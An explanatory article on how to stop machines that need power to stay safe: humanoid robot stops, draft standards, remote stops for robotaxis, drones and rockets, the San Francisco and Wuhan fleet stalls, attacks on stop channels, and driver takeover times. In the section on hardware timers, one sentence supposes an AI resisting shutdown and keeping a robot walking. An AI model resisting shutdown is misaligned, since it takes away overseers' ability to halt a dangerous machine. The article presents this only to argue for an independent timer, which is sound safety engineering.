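A two-legged robot stays upright by constantly adjusting its joints and placing its feet. If an emergency stop cuts its power, it falls, possibly onto the person the stop was supposed to protect. *Beyond the Collision*, a Machine Design article by Nathan Bivans of the safety equipment maker FORT Robotics, gives 150 pounds (68 kg) as a typical weight. A robot that heavy has 34 joules of kinetic energy when walking at 1 m/s. If its centre of mass is 90 centimetres above the floor, falling releases up to 600 joules, almost 18 times as much.

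A category 0 stop for a walking humanoid conflicts with ISO 13850 because it creates a new hazard and requires anyone about to press the button to consider who is nearby. The robot may fall on a person standing within a body's length of it.

Ding and colleagues call this the "fail-passive gap", since most machine standards assume that a machine without power is harmless. To find where certification fails, they built a small work cell in which a Unitree G1 humanoid moved a one-inch cube between two stations. A light curtain guarding the open side and an emergency stop button fed a safety PLC, which sent the stop command to the robot by wireless PROFIsafe. Engineers can rate this chain by established methods until the command leaves the PLC.

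A program on the robot's ordinary Linux computer receives the stop command and signals the balancing software to keep the robot still. Neither the computer nor the balancing software has a safety rating, so nobody can calculate a probability of dangerous failure for this last and most important step. The same computer also has to bring the robot to a standstill if the signal is lost.

Ding and colleagues tentatively compare the standing halt to a category 1 stop, but say the comparison depends on whether and when the power goes off. If the power stays on, the halt looks more like category 2, which the electrical standard does not allow for emergencies. A standing G1 would also drain its battery in less than four hours and then fall unless somebody had supported it.

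### Can the robot stop safely from here?

Even good balancing software cannot always bring a humanoid robot safely to rest. A robot with both feet on the floor can usually stand still, but one with a foot in the air and a heavy box in its hands may need to take another step to keep its balance, and there may be no room for it.

Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, treat this as a question of probability. For any state x of the robot, meaning its posture and movement at one instant, they define

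V(x) is the probability that the stopping program brings the robot to a stable stance within a time limit, without a fall or forbidden collision.

A state counts as stoppable if V(x) is at least a chosen threshold, such as 99%. Nobody can calculate V exactly for a machine with so many joints, so the team estimated it by simulation. They recorded states from a real robot at work, started a simulated copy in each, ran the stopping program and noted whether it succeeded. They then trained a neural network on these results to predict the probability of success for new states. Most states in normal work are easy to stop from, so the team concentrated later simulations on states where the network predicted poorly, near the boundary between stoppable and unstoppable.

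They then ran the network on a real G1. While the robot works, the network continuously estimates its chance of stopping safely. If the estimate falls below the threshold, the stopping program takes over without waiting for anyone to press a button. The most harmful mistake is classing an unstoppable state as safe, and the refined training reduced such mistakes with the same amount of simulation. But the method covers only a known task in a known setting. Ding and colleagues, three of whom also worked on this study, point out that the method gives statistical confidence, not a guarantee that an inspector could certify.

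The approach is consistent with *Physical AI Safety* (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026), which recommends testing industrial robots by withdrawing their permission to act at random points in a task. A stop that works every time when the robot is stationary may fail halfway through a lift.

### Sitting down before the power goes

Another option is what Bivans calls a controlled descent. The robot squats, kneels or sits while its motors still have power, and the power goes off once it has little distance left to fall. This is a category 1 stop in which the robot uses its motors to balance instead of brake.

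In March 2025, Agility Robotics announced a category 1 stop for Digit, a safety programmable logic controller (PLC) rated at performance level d, a stop button on the robot and a wireless control unit with a second button. The PLC, inside the robot, can intervene if the main control system makes a bad decision. Digit can also come to a controlled stop when it loses contact with the equipment around it, which should prevent the falls that the separate controller caused.

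Agility still kept every Digit at customer sites behind physical barriers. A barrier makes it much safer to cut the power, because a robot that collapses inside an empty enclosure damages only itself and whatever it is carrying. The company's newest model, Digit 5, is supposed to work without one. Agility's chief business officer, Daniel Diez, said that a warehouse can't put plexiglass walls around each of 150 robots, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). Digit 5 uses sensors and AI to detect people nearby, and can stop or sit down to avoid a collision. The company describes this mechanism as software-based.

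According to Koetsier's *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (2026), Digit 5 will also have a handheld stop from FORT. It gives a supervisor a separate way to trigger the stop, but the robot still has to get down safely by itself.

Bivans would go further and replace most abrupt stops with graded responses, such as slowing down or taking another route, chosen by a system that accounts for the robot's balance and surroundings. His company sells products for this market, but he is right that fewer abrupt stops would mean fewer falls. However, such a system adds software that can misjudge the situation, so the emergency stop button should be able to stop the motors without relying on it.

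### The draft standard for balancing robots

No published ISO standard specifies what a humanoid robot should do when someone presses the emergency stop button. According to the ISO proposal for a new standard, the industrial robot standard, ISO 10218, does not cover the risks of a robot moving around, and the standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that balance. A third standard, ISO 13482, does not cover factories.

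The new standard, ISO 25785-1, will apply to industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. By June 2026 it had reached the committee draft stage, when national standards bodies comment on the text, according to its ISO catalogue entry, *Robotics*. It still has to pass a wider vote and final approval. Novanta, which is helping to draft the standard, describes a three-year schedule that began in July 2025 in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026). That schedule points to publication in mid-2028, after Digit 5 is due to ship in 2027.

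The standard will cover only workplaces that keep the public out. It excludes homes, aircraft, road vehicles and robots that a person steers. A planned second part will deal with how factories build the robots it covers into their processes. According to Novanta, the drafters want to specify safe outcomes and leave the technical method to manufacturers. This makes sense while designs are changing quickly, but it requires an agreed way to measure whether a robot is stable. A study group of more than 60 people called for such measures and for tests of how robots behave when they fall, according to The Robot Report.

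### Faster machines and aircraft

A car at 100 km/h that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 5.6 seconds and 77 metres to stop. If it steers by wire, the emergency stop has to shut off the drive motor but keep the brakes and steering powered while the car slows down.

A multirotor drone has even less margin, because only its motors keep it in the air. If it lost power at 50 metres, it would hit the ground at about 110 km/h, ignoring air resistance. A parachute with its own battery and trigger makes it much safer to cut the motors, provided the drone is high enough for the parachute to open. The parachute doesn't need the flight software, so the emergency stop can again be independent of it.

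Humanoids are harder to stop safely by cutting the power, because they can fall over. A relay can connect a motor's windings to each other when the power goes off, which makes the motor hard to turn, so the knees fold slowly. The robot can still topple sideways mid-step. Mounting the arms and torso on a wide wheeled base keeps the robot upright without power, but it can then no longer climb stairs.

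### Back to depending on software

The longer a machine needs active control to stop safely, the longer the person at the button depends on software:

| Machine and type of stop | What must work after the press | If the software disobeys |
|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot, power off at once | Spring brakes | It stops anyway |
| Robot arm, brakes for a second, then loses power | Motor control for one second | It stops late |
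| Humanoid, sits down, then loses power on a timer | Balance control for a few seconds | It falls when the timer runs out |
| Humanoid, stands still with the power on | Balance control until somebody supports it | It may keep moving until its battery is empty |
| Drone, lands | Flight control until touchdown | It flies on, unless a separate switch cuts the motors |

Designers can make the necessary software smaller and more trustworthy. The program that makes a humanoid sit could run on its own safety-rated computer, with its own balance sensors, and take control of the joints from the main computer. It would be much simpler than the AI that plans the robot's work, and engineers could test it separately. But it would still have to keep a heavy machine balanced from almost any posture, which is much harder than opening a contactor.

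A hardware timer limits what happens if that program fails. Pressing the button would command the robot to sit and start a timer that cuts the power after three seconds, whatever the robot is doing. Faulty software, or an AI that resisted being shut down, could then keep a robot walking at 1.5 m/s for at most another 4.5 metres. A shorter timer would reduce that distance but cause more falls, because a robot following the command would have less time to sit down. The timer is the only part of the stop that the software can't override, though some designers may be tempted to leave it out because a falling robot is expensive and can hurt someone.

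## How do people stop a machine they cannot reach?

Nobody can press an emergency stop button on a driverless taxi across a city, a drone beyond the horizon or a rocket in flight. People have to stop these machines by radio or over a phone network, so a stop depends on the link and on the equipment that receives the command.

### Advice, driving and orders to a whole fleet

Most driverless car companies use remote assistance. When the automated driving system cannot tell how to proceed, for example at an unusual road closure, it sends a request to a person in an operations centre, who answers a question, approves a plan or suggests a path. *Express Terms* (2026), the text of new rules from California's Department of Motor Vehicles, distinguishes a remote assistant from a remote driver, who does at least some of the steering, braking or accelerating in real time.

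In February 2026 US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff work. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, replied in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) that its system follows a suggestion from remote staff only when it can do so safely. May Mobility wrote that its staff cannot override the vehicle. Tesla was the only company whose staff may drive a car remotely. They do so as a last resort, at up to 10 mph (16 km/h), and Tesla wrote that the automated driving system must first grant them access. Waymo had a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but had used it only in training.

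According to the letters, all seven channels run through the ADS, so none can stop the car independently of it. The companies have good reasons for this design, because an intruder who breaks into an advice channel cannot simply steer the car into a wall, and advice tolerates delay much better than driving does. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car covers 4.2 metres at 50 km/h, or 1.3 metres at Tesla's 10 mph limit. Most companies that disclosed an average one-way delay gave figures between 100 and 300 milliseconds, and May Mobility's worst case was 500 milliseconds.

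The software's veto does not catch all bad advice. Markey's office cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus after an assistant gave it incorrect information. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the ADS might also reject everything an assistant can suggest, in which case the car would stay where it was.

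A company can also send one command to its whole fleet, such as to pull over and park. This is the only remote method that lets one person reach a thousand cars in a few seconds. Zoox would presumably use it to obey a regulator's order to halt its robotaxis.

A geofence is a boundary on a digital map that a machine is programmed not to cross. The machine's software compares its position, usually from satellite signals, with the map, so the geofence fails if either the position or the software is wrong. The manufacturer can also remove it. The Chinese drone maker DJI built no-fly zones into its drones for years, then in January 2025 used a software update to replace them in the United States with warnings that the pilot can dismiss.

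### What happens when the link drops?

Designers have to decide in advance what a machine does when it loses contact, and the best choice depends on how dangerous stopping would be.

| Machine | Usual response to a lost link | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse robot on wheels | Stops | Standing still is nearly harmless |
| Driverless car | Pulls over if it can, otherwise stops in its lane | Stopping in traffic is risky, but so is driving on without help |
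| Small camera drone | Flies back to where it took off | It would fall if it cut its motors, and its battery is short |
| Large military drone | Flies a preset route and circles | It has fuel for hours, and the link often comes back |
| Attack drone that can find its own target | Continues | Otherwise an enemy could defeat it by jamming the link |
| Rocket soon after launch | Safety staff or an onboard system may destroy it | It cannot hover or turn back |

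The companies that answered Markey described different responses to a lost connection. Waymo wrote that its cars can keep driving without one until they find a suitable place to pull over. Motional's cars move to a safe position or stay where they are.

A machine's programmed responses to a lost link depend on its own software and can fail along with it. In August 2010 a US Navy helicopter drone, the Fire Scout, lost its link to its operators during a test flight in Maryland. A software fault kept it from flying home as programmed, and it travelled 23 miles (37 km) into restricted airspace near Washington before operators regained control. A year earlier, the US Air Force used a fighter to shoot down one of its own Reaper drones, which had stopped responding and was about to leave Afghan airspace.

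What a machine does when it loses contact also determines what someone with a jammer can do. Jamming can halt a machine that stops when it loses contact, like the factory robots with wireless stops. If the machine keeps going, jamming can prevent its owner from stopping it. Designers can reduce the problem by letting the machine continue for only a few minutes, but they still have to choose between these two risks. An attack drone that keeps flying when jammed has no working remote stop in the places where armies are most likely to use it.

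### Destroying a rocket in flight

A rocket's flight termination system is a clear example of an independent stop that works at a distance. A conventional system has two radio receivers with their own antennas and batteries, separate from the guidance computer, so a faulty guidance program cannot block a command to end the flight. A safety officer on the ground tracks the rocket and continuously estimates where its debris would land. If that point approaches a line drawn to protect people, the officer sends one command to arm the system and another to fire it. On many rockets, explosive charges then cut open the tanks, which ends the thrust and scatters the fuel before the rocket can carry it to the ground.

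The officer may have to end a flight without knowing that anything is wrong. In May 2017 Rocket Lab's first Electron rocket was flying normally when ground equipment lost its tracking data, because a contractor had set up the equipment incorrectly. Safety officials could no longer tell where the rocket was heading and ended the flight after four minutes, at an altitude of 224 km. Waiting would have been hard to justify, since a rocket moving at 3 km per second covers 30 km in ten seconds.

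Newer rockets can destroy themselves without a radio link to the ground. Since 2017 SpaceX's Falcon 9 has flown with an autonomous system whose separate onboard computers and navigation sensors check the flight against preset limits and fire the destruct charges if it breaks them. The system is still independent of the guidance software, but it depends on its own software and on the people who set the limits. In March 2024 the Japanese rocket Kairos destroyed itself five seconds after lift-off. Its maker, Space One, later found that engineers had overestimated the first stage's thrust, so a normal flight fell outside the permitted range.

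A termination system can also be too weak for the machine. On the first flight of SpaceX's Starship, in April 2023, the charges fired as intended, but the rocket held together for about another 40 seconds. SpaceX then strengthened the system.

A carmaker could fit a car with a separate receiver that passes a stop command to a small brake controller. The automated driving system (ADS) could not reprogram this controller, so a faulty ADS could not block the command. The controller would have to brake gently enough to avoid a skid, and the car might stop in a bad place.

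### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at a PG&E substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and darkened traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but the automated driving system sometimes requests confirmation from a remote assistant before it goes. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days.

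The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But they sent so many confirmation requests in a short period that the assistants fell behind, and some cars waited at intersections until somebody answered. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's Chinmay Jain said that the cars had coped with the early stages of the blackout and that the delays grew as it continued into the evening, The Voice of San Francisco reported.

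Just over 800 Waymo cars entered the blackout area between noon and 11 p.m., and the company counted 1,593 stoppages there, about two per car. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that the count covers stops of at least two minutes. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it seems to have confused stops with cars.

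People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. SFCTA also reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the substation fire. City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, once waiting on hold for 53 minutes. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked the company to take its cars off the streets, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

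Waymo suspended its service, ordered the fleet to pull over and park, and brought the cars back to its depots in waves. It could have sent that order earlier, but its protocol was to let riders finish their trips. The remote stop seems to have worked once Waymo sent the order.

Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". Smith suggests that poor sorting of requests can make delays compound, and noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Assistants would then need to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system handles each car separately. Waymo confirmed the backlog, but its account does not show how much these problems added to it. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout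 timeline* (2026) reported that the company at first withheld the number of stalled cars from state regulators as a trade secret. At the March hearing, Waymo still would not disclose how long the cars had blocked traffic.

Waymo can now notify the whole fleet of a regional blackout, so that cars cross intersections with dark signals without requesting human confirmation. This should prevent the same backlog, and the thousands of successful crossings suggest that the cars can usually manage without help, but it removes the human check. An earthquake or a flood would lead to different requests, which the cars might all send to the assistants at once.

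### How a queue can paralyse a fleet

A simplified example, with invented numbers that do not describe Waymo's operation, shows why the delays can grow so suddenly. Suppose 800 cars share 100 assistants, each request takes an assistant one minute, and a car stands still until it gets an answer.

On a normal day, each car drives for 20 minutes between requests, and each request takes an assistant one minute. Each car therefore makes a request every 21 minutes, so the fleet of 800 cars sends about 800 / 21 = 38 requests a minute. About 38 assistants are busy at any moment, and cars rarely wait.

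If requests become five times as frequent, each of the 800 cars drives for only four minutes before it needs help again. Without any waiting, a cycle of driving and getting help would take five minutes, and the fleet would send 160 requests a minute. But 100 assistants can answer only 100 a minute. The queue grows until waiting lengthens the cycle to 800 / 100 = 8 minutes, which brings requests down to the rate the assistants can handle. In each cycle, a car drives for four minutes, waits for three and gets help for one.

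| Illustration: 800 cars, 100 assistants | Normal day | Requests five times as frequent |
|---|---|---|
| Driving time between requests | 20 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Requests answered per minute | 38 | 100 |
| Average wait for an assistant | Almost none | 3 minutes |
| Cars driving at any moment | 762 | 400 |
| Cars getting help | 38 | 100 |
| Cars standing in the queue | Almost none | 300 |

Once the assistants are all busy, the average wait is

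W = N s / c − T − s,

where N is the number of cars, c the number of assistants, s the time per request and T the driving time between requests. With 70 assistants instead of 100, the wait would be 6.4 minutes and 450 cars would stand in the queue. If traffic jams made each request take two minutes, 100 assistants would leave cars waiting for ten minutes, and only 200 of the 800 would be moving.

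In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for its 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). That is far fewer per car than in the example, but Waymo told Markey that the ADS resolves the vast majority of its requests before anyone answers. The low ratio is therefore fine on an ordinary day but becomes a problem when many cars need an answer at the same time. Because there is usually spare capacity, the limit goes unnoticed until the fleet exceeds it.

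In the example, the queue would clear within about five minutes of requests returning to normal. San Francisco's traffic signals stayed dark for hours, and stopped cars held up other traffic, so a real fleet may recover much more slowly.

### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Police in Wuhan, China, began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. that robotaxis were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The cars belonged to Apollo Go, a service of the technology company Baidu, which had more than 1,000 of them in the city. A traffic officer said at least 100 had stopped, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026).

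The stopped robotaxis' doors still opened, but some riders were afraid to step out into heavy traffic. Local media reported that some stayed inside for nearly two hours. Several drivers hit the robotaxis from behind, though police reported no injuries.

Some riders who called for help got through much faster than others. One pressed the SOS button and within seconds reached an agent, who blamed a network fault and told the rider to get out, according to the Chinese site FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026). Another pressed the button repeatedly, was cut off each time, and phoned customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to the news portal Ifeng's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

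Baidu suspended the service throughout Wuhan the next day. The police attributed the stoppage to a "system failure" and kept investigating. Ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), published on the hundredth day after the stoppage, reports that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered their minimal-risk response of stopping where they were. This explanation fits what the agent told the rider, but it is a press account rather than an official finding. Baidu had still not disclosed the cause in early September.

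If that account is right, each car did what its designers intended. ETNews (2026), a South Korean newspaper, cites the Chinese technology site 36Kr as arguing that stopping can be right for one car but endanger the city when dozens of cars do it together. More assistants would have helped in San Francisco, where the link worked but there were too few people. They could have done little for cars in Wuhan that had no connection.

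The Chinese government responded by suspending new licences for "level four" vehicles, which drive themselves within set areas without a human backup. Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026) reports that the industry ministry and other agencies told local governments to tighten their safety reviews. The suspension kept companies from starting new tests or expanding. It also applied to Baidu's competitors Pony AI and WeRide, whose cars had not stalled.

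Chinese authorities were issuing permits again by 23 July (San Vicente, 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*). One went to Momenta for tests in Shenzhen (Tessier, 2026, *Robotaxis en Chine*). Apollo Go returned to three districts of Wuhan at the start of August, mostly on simpler suburban roads. In October, Xpeng received a licence to carry paying passengers in Guangzhou (China Economic Review, 2026, *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng*).

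A draft national standard completed in June addresses the reported fault more directly. It would require the automated driving system (ADS) to handle the situation itself when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. That would make a repeat of the Wuhan failure less likely. However, if a car can keep driving without the link, remote staff can no longer stop it by cutting the link, which is a crude but effective method.

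### California's 2026 rules

California adopted new rules for driverless vehicles in April 2026, partly to implement a state law, AB 1777. California Legislature's *CA AB1777* gave manufacturers until 1 July 2026 to set up an emergency phone line and fit each vehicle with a two-way voice device, so that a firefighter beside the car can talk to a remote operator. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes three requirements that bear directly on stopping or moving a vehicle:

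- Companies must answer first responders within 30 seconds.
- First responders must have access to the vehicle's manual override system.
- When emergency officials declare an area off limits, the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it.

Some provisions took effect immediately and others over the following months. The department can also limit a company's fleet size, speed or area of operation, and police can issue the company a notice when one of its cars commits a moving violation.

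The company must give its order within two minutes, but the cars have no fixed deadline for leaving. An earlier draft defined the area as one where driverless vehicles could not operate at all. The California DMV narrowed this wording after commenters objected that it went beyond the law, as its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains. The department's announcement still says that cars inside the area must leave and that a company can lose its permit for violations, which gives companies a strong incentive to get their cars out.

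An answer within 30 seconds would have made a large difference in San Francisco, where one city employee waited more than 50 minutes. An order to leave the area might have made things worse, because the blackout covered a third of the city and hundreds of departing cars would have crossed more dark traffic signals and sent more confirmation requests. Parking the cars, as Waymo eventually did, was probably better. An order to leave suits a single fire or crime scene, which cars can leave within a few streets.

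In Wuhan, cars without a connection could not have received an order. Manual override would have been the only useful part of the rules, and someone would still have had to walk to each car to use it.

The rules may also face a legal challenge. Inside Global Tech, a law blog, notes that the required voice device is a matter of vehicle design, which federal law may reserve for the national regulator.

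### A remote stop is also a way in

Whoever controls a remote stop can use it against the machine's owner, or on the owner's behalf if the machine is stolen. In spring 2022 Russian troops took about $5 million worth of John Deere farm machinery from a dealer in occupied Melitopol, in southern Ukraine, and moved some of it to Chechnya, more than 1,100 km away. CNN reported that a remote lock kept the machines from working. The thieves could still sell them for parts, but they could not harvest with them. The same lock would worry any farmer who was in a dispute with the manufacturer, or whose country was.

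In 2025 Ruter, the public transport company for the Oslo region, checked two of its buses for this kind of access: a new electric bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and an older one from the Dutch company VDL. It tested them underground to block other signals. Yutong could update its bus's software and run diagnostics over the mobile network, and it could also access the controls for the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that the manufacturer could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable. The VDL bus could not receive updates over the air.

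Ruter did not report that Yutong had ever misused this access or intended to, and it found that nobody could steer the bus remotely. Yutong said that it complied with the law and used the data for maintenance. Manufacturers probably have similar access to many modern vehicles that receive updates over the air. Ruter could disconnect the bus by removing its SIM card, but the bus would then stop receiving remote updates.

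Intruders have used stop channels too. In 2010 a former employee of a car dealership in Austin, Texas, used a colleague's login to disable more than 100 customers' cars. The dealership had installed devices in the cars to immobilise them if customers fell behind on their payments. The cars would not start, and some customers could not silence their horns. The system could not switch off an engine that was already running, which probably prevented crashes.

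In August 2023 somebody broadcast an emergency stop signal on a Polish railway radio network and halted about 20 trains near Szczecin. The network was old, and trains stopped without any check on who had sent the signal. That design is sensible if the main concern is letting a worker who sees an obstacle on the track stop every train nearby, but it also lets a stranger stop them. Nobody was hurt, since trains stopped under a signalling system are much safer than cars stopped on an elevated road.

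### Which defences help?

A company can set its machines to accept only authenticated commands. The sender's computer uses a secret key to compute a digital signature from the command, and the machine checks it with a matching key. A time or serial number inside the signed message lets the machine reject a valid command that an intruder has recorded and sent again. May Mobility told Markey that its system blocks expired and unauthorised commands, and Waymo and Tesla require staff to log in with a physical security device.

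Authentication would have stopped the false radio signal in Poland. It protects much less against a stolen login, as in Austin, and not at all against a manufacturer that misuses its own key, whether by choice or on a government's orders. It can also block a genuine stop command if a certificate has expired or a clock is wrong.

Local-only controls prevent remote intrusion. A bus without a SIM card accepts no commands over the mobile network, and its driver can still stop it. This defence is impractical for a fleet without drivers. In San Francisco, staff would have had to travel through gridlocked streets to reach hundreds of cars one at a time. Local controls work better as a backup for cars that no longer respond to remote commands than as the only way to stop a fleet.

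Split authority requires two or more people to approve a command. Suppose each keyholder has a 95% chance of being available in an emergency and a 1% chance of having lost control of the key to an intruder. If these chances are independent, the options compare as follows:

| Keys needed | Chance that a genuine stop goes through | Chance that an intruder can stop the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| One keyholder, one key | 95% | 1% |
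| Both of two | 90% | 0.01% |
| Any two of three | 99.3% | 0.03% |

Requiring any two of three keyholders to approve a stop protects better than a single keyholder against both a stolen key and a keyholder who can't respond. But these failures are rarely independent. If all three people work for the same company and log in through the same system, one break-in may expose every key, and one network failure may lock everybody out. Spreading the keys between the company, the city and a regulator would make the failures more independent, but it would slow the decision too much for a rocket's safety officer.

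Companies can also limit what a stolen command can do. An order that only blocks the next trip, like the lock on the Texan cars, strands people but does not stop moving cars on a motorway. A fleet-wide order could make cars pull over in small groups, which gives staff time to notice a false command and cancel it. A full stop within seconds would need more approvals than a gradual one. But if the cars are really malfunctioning, a gradual stop leaves them more time to do harm.

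All of these defences control who can send a stop command, but most rely on the ADS to carry it out. An ADS that checks the signature can still fail to carry out a valid command, either through a fault or because somebody has altered its program. A separate receiver like a rocket's would prevent that, but it would need very strict authentication, because an intruder who gained access to it could stop the car and the ADS could not prevent it.

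## Who may stop the machine, and do they act in time?

An emergency stop button and a signed radio command work only when a person uses them. That person has to notice the danger, have permission to act, and decide to do so. A car on a motorway travels about 30 metres during each second of delay.

### How quickly do drivers take over?

The best measurements of how quickly people intervene come from automated cars that hand control back to a driver. Takeover time runs from the alarm, or from the event that should prompt the driver, until the driver first steers, brakes or presses a button. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, gathered 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

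Much of that range reflects how urgent the situation was. The slowest group had a 60-second countdown and used about a third of it. Drivers took 2.25 seconds on average in urgent situations, such as a collision at most eight seconds away, and 3.95 seconds when there was little threat.

Comparisons within single experiments show what affects how quickly drivers take over. Drivers holding a phone or other device took 1.33 seconds longer on average. They were one second faster the second time they had to take over. They were also 1.41 seconds faster with an alarm they could hear or feel than with a purely visual one, though few studies tested this.

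Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, cites 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, which averaged 1.14 seconds. But the people in those cars were test drivers whose job was to watch the road, so the figure is probably a poor guide to how quickly someone reading email would take over.

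A newer meta-analysis of 51 studies partly contradicts the findings of Zhang and colleagues. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, Sekadakis and Yannis (2025) found that urgent requests lengthened takeover time by 37% and that heavy traffic shortened it. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite in both cases. Sekadakis and Yannis also found that faster takeovers were associated with harsher braking and swerving, more weaving within the lane and moderately more crashes.

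Some drivers are also much slower than average. Liang and colleagues list an experiment in which young drivers who had been reading took an average of 3.61 seconds to respond, with a standard deviation of 1.79. If their times followed a log-normal curve, a lopsided shape common in reaction times, one driver in 20 would need seven seconds or more, and about one in 120 would need more than ten.

Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, recorded 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on ordinary roads. The cars had partial automation, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. They analyzed 6,206 takeovers in which the driver continued following the lane or the car in front. In about two-thirds of those that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system switched off, so these drivers were clearly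 watching.

Even so, taking control did not end the danger. In 2,031 cases the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of them, the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) fell lower in the next five seconds than it had in the previous five. When drivers braked, it reached its lowest point an average of about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. Some of this is unavoidable because the gap keeps closing until the brakes take effect. But a takeover time that ends when the driver first touches the pedal leaves out about a second in which the time to collision is still falling.

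### Ten seconds on a motorway

At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), a driver who takes three seconds to respond travels 90 metres in that time. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping on motorways at up to 130 km/h, sets out the handover rules for cars that let the driver look away.

When the system reaches its limits, it must demand that the driver take over, and it keeps driving in the meantime. It must step up the warning within four seconds. If the driver still does not respond, the car starts to stop by itself, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the first demand. After a severe failure, it may start to stop immediately.

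In ten seconds at 30 m/s, the car covers 300 metres. It should then brake at no more than 4 m/s², which takes at least another

30² / (2 × 4) = 112 metres.

If nobody responds, the car comes to rest more than 410 metres from where the alarm first sounded. At 130 km/h the distance is about 525 metres. This is safe only if the automation can keep driving until the car stops, so the rules require the system itself to brake or swerve for sudden hazards rather than rely on the driver.

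A ten-second warning to take control is a compromise. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), Liang and colleagues gave drivers a fixed seven seconds, at three traffic densities and with memory tasks of varying difficulty, and found that this was often too short for safety and comfort. They also conclude that very early requests reduce alertness and may look like false alarms. They propose that the car predict how long each driver will need and add a margin, which requires more software to judge the driver correctly.

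Regulation 157 already relies on software for part of that judgement. The car must check for signs such as blinking or deliberate head movements. If it has not detected at least two kinds in the last 30 seconds, it must treat the driver as unavailable and give a warning. If the warning lasts 15 seconds, the car must demand that the driver take over.

The regulation's detailed clauses limit the driver's ability to override the system, although its introduction says the driver can do so at any time. The force needed on the steering wheel may depend on whether the software classifies the driver as attentive. The software may also weaken or suppress a driver's input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision. There is a good reason for this, since a driver who wakes suddenly might jerk the wheel towards the next lane. But it makes the override depend on the same software's perception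 of the road, and in a car that steers by wire, the driver has no mechanical link to the wheels with which to overpower the system.

### Why attention falls as the machine improves

A driver who has to correct the car every few minutes keeps watching it. If the car needs help only once a year, the driver goes hundreds of hours without incident and comes to see watching as pointless. The driver also loses the practice that made the second takeover one second faster than the first.

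If f is the number of dangerous failures per kilometre and q is the share that the driver misses, the accident rate is

f × q.

If a system fails once every 1,000 km and the driver misses 5% of the failures, there is one accident every 20,000 km. If an improved version fails once every 10,000 km, but the driver has stopped paying attention and misses half of the failures, the accident rate is the same. Once failures are more than 20,000 km apart, the car is safer than in either case even if nobody is watching. The danger is greatest before that point, when the car is reliable enough that the driver stops paying attention but still needs the driver to intervene.

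These numbers are invented, and real values of q are hard to measure. *Effect of partially automated driving on mental workload* (2025) cites preliminary crash data suggesting that partial automation may lead drivers to disengage from driving. Regulators take the problem seriously, and in December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars over Autosteer, its automatic steering feature, with a software update that added alerts and restrictions.

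### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The car was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last few seconds:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds before impact | The car's radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
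| Until 1.2 seconds before | The software keeps changing its classification and fails to predict her path |
| 1.2 seconds before | The software recognises that a collision is imminent but holds back its response for one second |
| 0.2 seconds before | An alarm sounds |
| 0.02 seconds before | The operator takes the steering wheel |
| 0.7 seconds after | The operator brakes |

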